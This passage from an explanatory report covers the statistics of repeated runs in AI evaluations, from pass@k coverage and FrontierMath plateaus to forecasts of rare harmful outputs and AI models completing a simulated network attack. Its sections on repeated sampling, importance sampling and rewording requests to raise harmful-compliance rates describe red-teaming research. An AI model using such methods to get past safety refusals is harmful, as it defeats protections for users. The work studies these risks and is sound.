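Bay and Yearick analysed two public logs. The first, released by Brown and colleagues in 2024, contains up to 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models on school and competition mathematics. The attempts at each problem were drawn independently, so there was no within-task dependence. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was still between 0.41 and 0.61, entirely because some problems were harder than others.

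In the second log, a Llama model with one billion parameters answered each of 500 competition problems 256 times in each of five sessions, at a temperature of 0.8. Bay and Yearick compared each problem's success rate across the sessions and subtracted the variation that 256 independent runs would produce by chance. The remaining within-task correlation was about 0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0005 to 0.0009. The ICC from difficulty was 0.402, so difficulty accounted for almost all of the correlation.

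If a correlation of 0.0007 applied equally to every task, 256 runs from one session would estimate the success rate on a single task about as precisely as 217 independent runs. The effect on a ceiling claim would also be small. For a task with a true success rate of 1%, the chance of 299 straight failures would rise from 5% to about 6.5%, assuming that the rate follows a beta distribution across sessions. The evaluator would need about 330 runs instead of 299 to bring it back to 5%.

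Bay and Yearick call this second log "dependent-draw", a name that makes the test sound harder than it was. They also say that standard decoding makes runs on the same task independent by construction, and this log came from one fixed model with fixed settings. Answers to a typical problem repeat about as much as if the model were choosing among thirteen equally common answers. But 256 independent rolls of a thirteen-sided die would also repeat, so repetition isn't evidence that one run affects another.

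The result is good evidence that ordinary sampling from a small model behaves as expected, but much weaker evidence about agents that use tools, leave files behind or depend on busy servers. The measurement would also miss a cause present in all five sessions, and would dilute the effect of one that links only small groups of runs. For example, if a server handled runs in groups of four, a correlation of 0.06 within each group would average about 0.0007 over all pairs in a session.

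Making runs affect one another can increase the share of problems that at least one run solves. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, linked ten runs of a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank response and fills in its words over many passes. When one run chose a word at some position, their method made the other runs less likely to choose it there. On 600 school mathematics problems, ten independent runs solved 89.7% of the problems at least once, and ten linked runs solved 93.5%, even though linking lowered the average success rate of a single run from 70.0% to 68.2%.

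The shared-success-rate model from the previous section can't produce this effect, because it only allows correlations of zero or more. Helcig and Jaggi prove that linking ten runs without changing their individual success rates can raise coverage on a problem by at most 35 percentage points. The gain reaches this limit when each run succeeds 10% of the time. Ten independent runs would reach 65% coverage, while runs arranged so that exactly one always succeeds would reach 100%. Their method also changed the individual success rates, so the 3.8-point gain in the experiment doesn't measure the effect of dependence alone.

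### When every run uses the same prompt

Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt and a minimal one for the same problems. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the median gap between the two average scores was 0.8 percentage points. For 11 of these models, the gap was no larger than run-to-run noise would produce. The other three scored higher with the detailed prompt, by 3.6 points for Qwen-Turbo, 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 5.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of these three gaps is at least three times its standard error for this fixed set of problems, assuming the runs are independent.

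Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a single pass through the benchmark with the minimal prompt has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The best of ten such passes is expected to beat the average by about 4.1 points, which is less than the detailed prompt adds to the average. An evaluator who ran the benchmark ten times using only the minimal prompt could therefore report a best result below the score the model typically reaches with the detailed prompt.

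The average gap across models would overstate the effect of the prompt for most models and understate it for these three. Two prompts are also too few to show how scores vary across all reasonable wordings, especially since these two differ in how much instruction they give, not just in phrasing. Each prompt ran as a separate job, so a difference between jobs could have contributed to the gaps.

A model can have similar benchmark averages under two prompts but solve different tasks under each. If one wording helps on ten tasks and hurts on ten others, the average stays the same, but coverage over both prompts may be higher than under either one.

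Larger changes to a prompt can change what the task requires. When Zhang and Martinez removed the reference answer from the grading prompt, each model had to solve the question before it could grade the response. On the harder of the two sets of answers, all seven models accepted correct responses more often than incorrect ones with the reference answer in the prompt, but not without it. Collecting more ratings without the reference answer would not have revealed that the models could tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

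### Temperature, caching, memory and servers

Temperature can change the ICC even if the runs are independent. At low temperatures a model tends to repeat its most likely answer, which pushes the success rate on each task towards 0% or 100%. Higher temperatures make less likely answers more common, so the model may solve more tasks at least once but get fewer right on a typical run. Zhou and colleagues tested only at a temperature of 0.3 and warn that their ICCs may not apply at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, which are common in pass@k studies.

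Helcig and Jaggi measured this trade-off on 600 school mathematics problems, with ten independent runs per problem.

| Temperature | Average success rate | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| 1.5 | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.8% | 79.9% |
| 2.5 | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| 3.0 | 16.7% | 62.8% |

The best temperature for a single run was 0.8, but ten runs solved the most problems at 2.5. These numbers come from one diffusion model, and the same temperatures could ruin another model's output. An evaluator who picks the temperature with the best average result may be choosing a poor one for a best-case claim.

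At temperature 0, the model produced ten identical answers to each problem. In a related test with a different decoding mode, it solved 73.0% of the problems whether the researchers counted one run or ten. If a system always repeats its answer, a hundred failures on a problem give no more information than one. Hosted models are often less predictable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' scores varied even at temperature 0, so an evaluator should check whether outputs are identical before counting them as separate runs.

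A cache that returns a stored answer for every later request would also make repeated runs identical, at any temperature. If it did this for every problem, the ICC would be 1. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only Qwen-Turbo came close, with an ICC of 0.95, and it still had mixed results on some problems. The ICC can't show whether the repeated results came from a cache or from a consistent model. Comparing the full outputs would help, since two independent runs at a moderate temperature are unlikely to produce the same long answer word for word.

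Shared memory, such as files left by an earlier attempt, can make later runs more successful than earlier ones. An evaluator can check for this by recording the order of the runs and comparing early success rates with late ones. She can also remove the most obvious cause by restoring a clean copy of the environment before each run.

A software update, heavy traffic on the provider's servers or a slow grader can affect every run in a session. In the coding study, 7.3% of runs failed because LeetCode's judge marked the program as too slow, and Zhou and colleagues note that the judge's timing can differ between submissions of the same code. If the judge was slow for a whole batch, correct programs could fail together, and the evaluator would mistake a grading problem for a limit of the model.

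### What a small pilot can measure

An evaluator can estimate the ICC from a pilot with only two runs per task. Let R be the number of runs on each task and p the share of them that succeed. She then calculates:

within = average over tasks of [R/(R − 1)] × p(1 − p)

between = variance of p across tasks − within/R

ICC = between / (between + within)

Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks twice each. The model passes both runs on four tasks, fails both on four, and gets mixed results on two. The average variance within tasks is 0.10, and the variance of the tasks' pass rates is 0.222. Subtracting 0.10/2 from 0.222 leaves a between-task variance of 0.172, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.10), or 0.63.

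The subtraction is necessary because p varies by chance even if all tasks are equally hard. Without it, a large pilot with two runs per task and a true ICC of zero would give an estimate of about 0.33. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* omits the subtraction. Its ICC for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level falls from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64, and it recommends 8 to 32 trials for a stable estimate. But applying the missing term to the 64-trial results predicts five of the six two-trial ICCs to within about 0.01, so most of the apparent need for more trials comes from the paper's formula. With 64 trials the bias is less than 0.01, so the ICCs in the first table are usable.

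Zhou and colleagues tested how well small pilots work with the corrected formula. They estimated each model's ICC from half of the problems and compared it with the ICC on the other half. The average error was about 0.10 with two runs per problem and 0.08 with all five. Most of the error came from how the problems were split, so an evaluator who can do more runs would usually learn more about the ICC by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones.

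Two ratings per answer are too few for an evaluator who is measuring an AI grader without human labels, because she has to estimate both the grader's error rates and the correlation between its ratings. Zhang and Martinez prove that four ratings are not always enough and that five are enough in almost all cases, although their simulated estimates were still poor when the correlation was very high.

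Even a fairly accurate ICC is a weak basis for predicting the results of many runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 54% of its runs with the detailed prompt, and its ICC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.74. If its success rates follow a beta distribution with that mean, reaching 95% coverage would take about 2,000 runs per problem at the central ICC estimate, about 170 at the lower end of the interval, and about 90,000 at the upper end. Zhou and colleagues found that beta distributions predicted pass@3 with an average bias of about one percentage point, but that doesn't show they would work for thousands of runs.

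A pilot can show which tasks need more runs, but not that a task is impossible. After five failures in five runs, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 45%.

An evaluator can check for within-task dependence by splitting a pilot between two days. Suppose she runs each task twice on each day and the average success rate is 50%. If two runs of a task agree 90% of the time when they are from the same day, their correlation is 0.8. If they agree 85% of the time when they are from different days, their correlation is 0.7. The formula that combines the two sources of correlation then gives a within-task correlation of (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. A five-point gap in agreement can therefore indicate strong dependence, but with only 100 tasks, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

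The same comparison works for prompts or servers. She should run both prompts on both days, in mixed order, so that a change in the service doesn't look like an effect of the wording. Zhou and colleagues also recommend recording the time of each request or interleaving requests.

A pilot under one condition can't provide any of these comparisons, however many runs it has. Helcig and Jaggi tested their model in two decoding modes, one that fills in the whole response at once and one that works through it in blocks of 32 tokens. At the same temperature and on the same problems, ten independent runs solved 67.0% of the problems at least once in the first mode and 89.7% in the second. An evaluator who had tested only the first mode could have measured the ICC in that mode precisely without learning that the model would solve many more problems in the other.

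## What large repeated-sampling experiments found

Few evaluators can afford thousands of runs per task, but some research groups have done enough to check how coverage grows in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do today, but researchers still use the data to test forecasts of coverage.

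### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

The last column of the table shows what coverage would have been if every problem had the same success rate.

| Model and tasks | Attempts per problem | Average success rate | Coverage | Coverage with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | over 99.9% |
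| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software issues | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Eight Pythia models, programming contests | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | – |

With 250 attempts per issue, the DeepSeek model solved more of the software issues than the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Every coverage figure in the table is far below the equal-rates figure, because a model's successes are concentrated on the problems that are easy for it.

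The Pythia models are the exception to the rising curves, since none of them solved a single programming problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. By the rule of three, 10,000 failures on a problem imply that a model's success rate on it is below about 0.03%.

On most of the curves, each tenfold increase in runs added a similar amount of coverage. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Coverage is 19% after ten runs, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Most of the gain from each tenfold increase comes from solving the rest of one group and part of the next, so growth stops when no harder groups remain.

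Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this explanation on 128 mathematics problems from the same data. On each problem, the chance that every run failed shrank exponentially, as it should for independent runs. The benchmark average improved only as a power law because a few problems had tiny success rates. They also proved that a power law appears for large k when the distribution of success rates near zero follows one. Roughly, this requires the share of problems below a low success rate to shrink by the same factor each time that rate is cut tenfold. If that factor is two, ten times as many runs halve the share of problems still unsolved.

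The explanation also accounts for an exception in a second dataset, for which researchers repeatedly tried to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request at least once within the allotted attempts, so there was no group of requests it complied with only very rarely, and the success rate of the attempts rose faster than any power law.

Ten thousand runs reveal the distribution of success rates only down to about one in 10,000. To extend the curve further, an evaluator has to assume that the distribution keeps the same shape below that point. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula log(coverage) = a × k^b, with a and b both negative for a rising curve. The formula fitted most of the data well but fitted a set of formal mathematical proofs poorly. Whatever the data, the coverage it predicts approaches 100% as k grows. That limit was wrong in one of their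 own tests, where an incorrect answer in the key for one of the 128 school mathematics problems kept the larger Llama model below full coverage.

A user may also be unable to pick out the right answer even when coverage is high. On the mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the share of correct final answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best when the final answer was the most common one or the one a scoring model rated highest.

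### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

If coverage kept growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, it would eventually reach 100% on any benchmark. Epoch AI tested whether this growth continues in October 2025, with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. The correct answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses were unlikely to inflate the result.

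| Runs | Coverage | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5's gain shrank by about one point with each doubling of the number of runs, whereas logarithmic growth would have added 5.4 points every time and reached 56% after 32 runs. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the next doubling, to 64 runs, would add half a point, and later ones would add nothing. Epoch allowed for gains to continue somewhat longer and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

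The estimate applies only to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting with ten times its usual token budget. The larger budget had already raised the score from 25% to 29%. Epoch meant to use the high reasoning setting, but a software bug selected the medium one. Epoch expects that the high setting would raise the limit by a few points at most.

Epoch checked this estimate with the follow-up described earlier, in which GPT-5 failed all 1,000 new runs on ten unsolved problems. Epoch had drawn the ten at random from the 125 problems that no model in its records had solved. It concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more tries.

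That conclusion is reasonable for ruling out a very large group of solvable problems, but ten problems are a small sample. If 31 of the 125 problems were solvable within 100 more tries, they would add almost 11 points to coverage, yet a random ten would include none of the 31 about 5% of the time. The shrinking gains in the table are therefore better evidence of a plateau than the extra 1,000 runs.

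Another possibility is that the success rates are small but not zero. If each of the ten problems had a success rate of 1 in 1,024, as in Epoch's ten-step example, the 1,000 new runs would still have had a 38% chance of producing no success. Epoch would still describe such problems as "within reach", so a plateau at 32 or even 132 runs doesn't show that the remaining problems are out of reach by that definition.

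### Most models solved the same problems

Epoch's figure of 57% for all models combined, or 165 of the 290 problems, came from six groups of runs.

| Group of runs | Number of runs | Coverage | Problems no other group solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Other experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
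| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent solved mostly the same problems. GPT-5 solved 134 and ChatGPT Agent solved 142, and Epoch's counts imply that they had 124 in common. If each had solved a random selection of the benchmark, they would have had about 66 in common.

Epoch AI took the overlap as a sign that models from different developers have similar skills. Problems that vary widely in difficulty would also produce overlap, because every model tends to solve the easy ones first. And when the answer key is wrong on a problem, all models fail it, however different their skills are.

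ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other group solved, the most of any group. Epoch attributes this to web search, which only ChatGPT Agent had. Some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure published results. Because ChatGPT Agent differed from GPT-5 in its tools as well as its model, the 14 problems don't show that it reasons differently.

To estimate a limit for the whole collection, Epoch started from 57% and added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It then added 6 points for all the other models, assuming they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent, for a total of 70%. Epoch also assumed that none of these gains would overlap, which pushes the estimate up, and called this part of the exercise guesswork. It set aside 10% of the benchmark for faulty problems and concluded that the models of the time probably couldn't solve the remaining 20% or so.

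### One dataset, three limits

The 70% figure depends heavily on how the gains shrink. Epoch assumed that each doubling adds about one percentage point less than the one before. Two other rules match every measured value to within one percentage point.

| Rule for the gain from each doubling | Limit for GPT-5 | Limit for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One point smaller each time | 47% | 55% |
| Smaller by a constant fraction (28% for GPT-5, 17% for ChatGPT Agent) | 50% | 69% |
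| Proportional to 1/(j + c) at the j-th doubling | no limit below 100% | no limit below 100% |

Under the first rule, the gains reach zero after a few doublings. Under the second, they never reach zero but add up to a finite total, and coverage approaches its limit as a power law. Under the third, the gains shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, so coverage eventually reaches 100%. With c = 1, which fits GPT-5, coverage would still be only 60% after a million runs.

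The choice between the first two rules hardly matters for GPT-5, but their limits differ by 14 points for ChatGPT Agent, which had only 16 runs. If Epoch had used the constant-fraction rule in its sum for the whole collection, the total would have been about 100%, which is no cap. More runs would separate the rules only slowly: after 128 runs of ChatGPT Agent, eight times as many as Epoch had, the first two rules' predictions would still differ by only about three points.

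Epoch acknowledged that it could not rule out a very slowly growing function with no upper limit. An evaluator who names a limit should therefore state the assumption behind it, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends. GPT-5's measured coverage was 46% after 32 runs and growing slowly. The data support a limit near 50% only under an assumed rule for how coverage grows with more runs.

### What later models did

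GPT-5.4 Pro soon matched the limit that Epoch had estimated for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the newer model scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, or about 145 problems, while GPT-5 had needed 32 runs to solve 134.

This doesn't contradict the estimate for GPT-5, because GPT-5.4 Pro is a different model. It also doesn't show whether the newer model could solve new kinds of problem. Earlier models had already solved 165 problems, so GPT-5.4 Pro could have scored 50% just by solving those more reliably. For this reason, Epoch had proposed separating gains on previously solved problems from gains on new ones.

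In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Its 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10%, which Epoch considered cautious. Some of the errors may have had little effect on scores, so 42% can't simply replace 10% in the earlier calculation. But any wrong answer in the key keeps coverage below 100%, even for a model that could solve every problem.

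The most dramatic change came on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems that the 32-run experiment did not include. The first row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the last from a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

| Record holder | Problems in the set | Score | Solved at least once by any model |
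|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 48 | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43, after correction | 97.6% | 100% |

When GPT-5 Pro held the record, all the models together had solved nine Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved about 18 on its own. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Part of the final jump may come from the corrections, since the sets of 48 and 43 problems are not directly comparable.

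A model can solve a problem without doing the work the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI could access with its results on the others, and found no statistically significant difference.

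None of the Tier 4 results test the 70% estimate for Tiers 1–3. That estimate was about models available in October 2025, and it could be correct for them even if a later model solves every problem. Predicting what future models will do requires evidence about how models improve, which repeated runs of current models don't provide.

Extrapolating across models has a similar problem. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied how success on 128 school mathematics problems grew with the computing power used to train Pythia models. Their formula includes a constant for error that further training can't remove. For single attempts, the constant was about 2 on a logarithmic scale, which implies a ceiling on the success rate of e⁻², or 14%. In a second formula, which treated model size and training data separately,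 the constant was 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%. With a few hundred attempts per problem, the constant was zero in both formulas and the ceiling disappeared. Current models solve most problems of this kind at the first attempt, so neither low ceiling was a limit on language models in general.

### Forecasting coverage from a small sample

Evaluators who can't run a model thousands of times can try to predict the results from fewer runs. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) count the successes on each problem, then find the beta distribution of success rates most likely to have produced those counts. They use this method, which they call a beta-binomial fit, to calculate coverage for larger k.

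They tested the forecasts on existing logs with 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and compliance with harmful requests. In their main comparison, the forecasts used 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per problem for a set of 128, and predicted coverage for up to 1,000 attempts per problem, roughly thirteen times as many. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the measured coverage across the models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

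One alternative, drawing a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes, often predicted coverage above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues explain that a curve can have two parts, one that dominates early and one that dominates late. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k runs is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1. Such a line through the values at one and ten runs predicts that 0.24% will remain unsolved after 1,000 runs, but the true figure is 2.6%.

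Schaeffer and colleagues proposed the other alternative, which sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution. In their own simulations, this method estimated the exponent of a power law with about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that it consistently underestimated coverage for large k because the bins put too much weight on very low success rates.

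The new method may do worse on real tasks than in their simulations. In one simulation, with 256 attempts spread over 64 problems, its typical error in predicted coverage at k = 1,000 was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method. But the method's main assumption is that success rates follow a beta distribution, and the simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a special case of that distribution. Expected coverage was also 99.9%, which left little room to overestimate it.

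The assumption can fail when some problems are impossible. In a simulation, half the problems had a success rate of 30% and the other half had a success rate of zero. True coverage levelled off at 50%, and the forecast was too high when every problem received the same number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues reduced the error by giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. They also tried a version of the method that allows for a group of impossible problems.

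A beta distribution matched to GPT-5's coverage after one and two runs in Epoch's data predicts coverage of between 51% and 52% after 32 runs, but the actual figure was 46%. Fitting the success counts for each problem would use more information than those two averages, but a forecast that is five points too high at 32 runs is a poor basis for a claim about 1,000 runs.

With 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000. The method also assumes that the success rate on each problem stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failed attempts.

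### A line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the worst of many prompts is to produce a harmful output when the evaluator has tested only a small sample of them. The runs differ in their prompts, so this forecast is about the maximum across many conditions, whereas the previous one was about the maximum across repeated attempts under one condition.

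The researchers measured the probability p that each prompt would produce the behavior, then converted it to a score, −log(−log p). If the scores have the Gumbel-type upper tail described earlier, the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the highest probability, p, is typically 0.001% among 100 prompts and 0.01% among 1,000. Then −log p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, which is 0.8 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by 0.8 again, the highest probability among 100,000 prompts is about 0.28%.

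In their main test, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, an extrapolation of up to 900-fold. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

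The line through the ten highest scores underestimated the true probability in 34% of cases, and the normal distribution did so in 72%. An overestimate is the safer error when someone wants to show that a model rarely does something, but an evaluator who reported an overestimate as a measured best case would be exaggerating.

Most of those tests measured the probability of one particular text, which a researcher can calculate without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test with 10,000 prompts, the team estimated each probability from repeated outputs. The average error was about 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%.

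A line based on ten scores can change considerably if the sample includes one unusual prompt. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it can't anticipate a new kind of prompt. People trying to make a model misbehave are likely to violate that assumption, because they change their prompts in response to what works.

### Making rare outputs more common

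When a model produces an outcome once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Importance sampling can take far fewer. She runs an altered version of the model that produces the outcome more often, and then weights each success to correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes output x, q(x) is the same probability for the altered model, and h(x) is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 outputs from the altered model are successes, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated success rate is then 0.02%. At that rate, 500 runs of the original model would contain no success 90% of the time.

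Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. For each request, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The two generally agreed, and the researchers report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

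The ordinary samples also show how much a single run can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. An AI judge graded those answers, so grading errors could account for some of the rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

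The evidence for the method is weakest for the rarest outputs. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful outputs in 10,000 ordinary samples, so their comparison doesn't test the estimates for those requests. Some of their published rates are below one in a billion, far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. Even ten successes in 10,000 samples leave a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

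The method also showed that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the highest estimate among 25 rewrites was 19%, while the original wording had a rate of about one in a million. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be useless as an upper limit on the rate across all wordings of the request.

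To forecast the worst case for new prompts, the researchers estimated the distribution of rates from 30% of the rewritten requests and applied the F(x)ⁿ formula to the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the observed values. But they split the prompts at random, so rewrites of the same request could end up in both groups, which makes the test easier than forecasting for unfamiliar requests.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. It also requires that the altered model can produce every output the original can. Mixing the two models guarantees this in principle, but the altered model may still almost never produce one kind of success, and a few hundred samples will then miss it.

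*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this kind of failure in very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The randomness in these experiments came from the input text. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event, so it estimated the probability as exactly zero. A second method, which recombined the models' internal signals, avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu developed a third method that was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The second method did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty.

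An importance-sampling estimate of zero is weaker evidence for a ceiling claim than it looks. If every run of the altered model fails, the rule of three bounds only that model's success rate. The original model might still succeed in a way that the altered one almost never tries.

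## Published best-case claims and the runs behind them

Tests of the newest models usually involve far fewer runs than these sampling experiments, because one attempt at a long task can take 15 hours and cost more than $200. Many best-case claims about such models are based on ten attempts or fewer.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the model completed it in six of ten attempts.

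Three successes in ten runs and six in ten both prove that the model can complete the attack under AISI's conditions, but neither count gives a precise success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the counts alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better.

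These results don't show that the two checkpoints are equal either. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would produce a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding one. Other evidence does show a difference. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed, and Epoch AI describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early internal version.

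OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put the two models at a similar level, and Epoch agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version of Mythos Preview. Equal counts alone would be weak evidence for this, because a model with a true success rate of 15% gets exactly three successes in ten attempts about 13% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50% does so about 12% of the time.

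AISI called Mythos Preview the first model to solve The Last Ones from start to finish, which implies that every earlier model had failed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten attempts with the full 100-million-token budget. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Four other models had only five attempts each at that budget, and five failures are consistent with a rate of up to 45%. A model that succeeded 30% of the time would fail five times in a row in 17% of cases, so AISI could easily have missed an earlier model that was just as good.

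Unequal numbers of runs also affect AISI's chart, which shades the range between the worst and best run at each token budget. For three of the models, the number of runs drops from 15 to five at ten million tokens. If results are normally distributed, the expected range is about 3.5 standard deviations for 15 runs and 2.3 for five, so the shaded band would narrow by about a third at that point even if the true spread stayed the same.

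The token budget can matter more than the number of attempts. In its suite of shorter security tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to compare results over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Two Erdős problems or five

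Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives two best-case figures for one model. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them as significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

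Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and several versions of the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems, or 7%.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs suggest that larger budgets contributed more than repeated attempts to the rise from two problems to five. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have fitted within the benchmark's limit, while every success on the other two cost less. Repeating the original test might therefore not have solved any more problems. Epoch keeps the figures separate and gives 3% as the model's score.

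Repetition did help with the larger budgets. If GPT-6 Astra solves problems 548 and 571 one time in three, three attempts at each would solve both only about half the time. There may be similar problems among the unsolved ones, most of which had between two and five attempts. Two straight failures on a problem are consistent with a success rate of up to 78%.

The comparison with the other models is also weak. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would have solved both half the time. Since GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, Epoch could learn more by running the other models several times on those two problems than by repeating the whole benchmark.

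False successes are unlikely on this benchmark because a solution counts only if it passes an automatic check in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. However, a model could find a correct proof and still fail because it runs out of money before finishing the Lean version, which can be much longer. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

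### What system cards report

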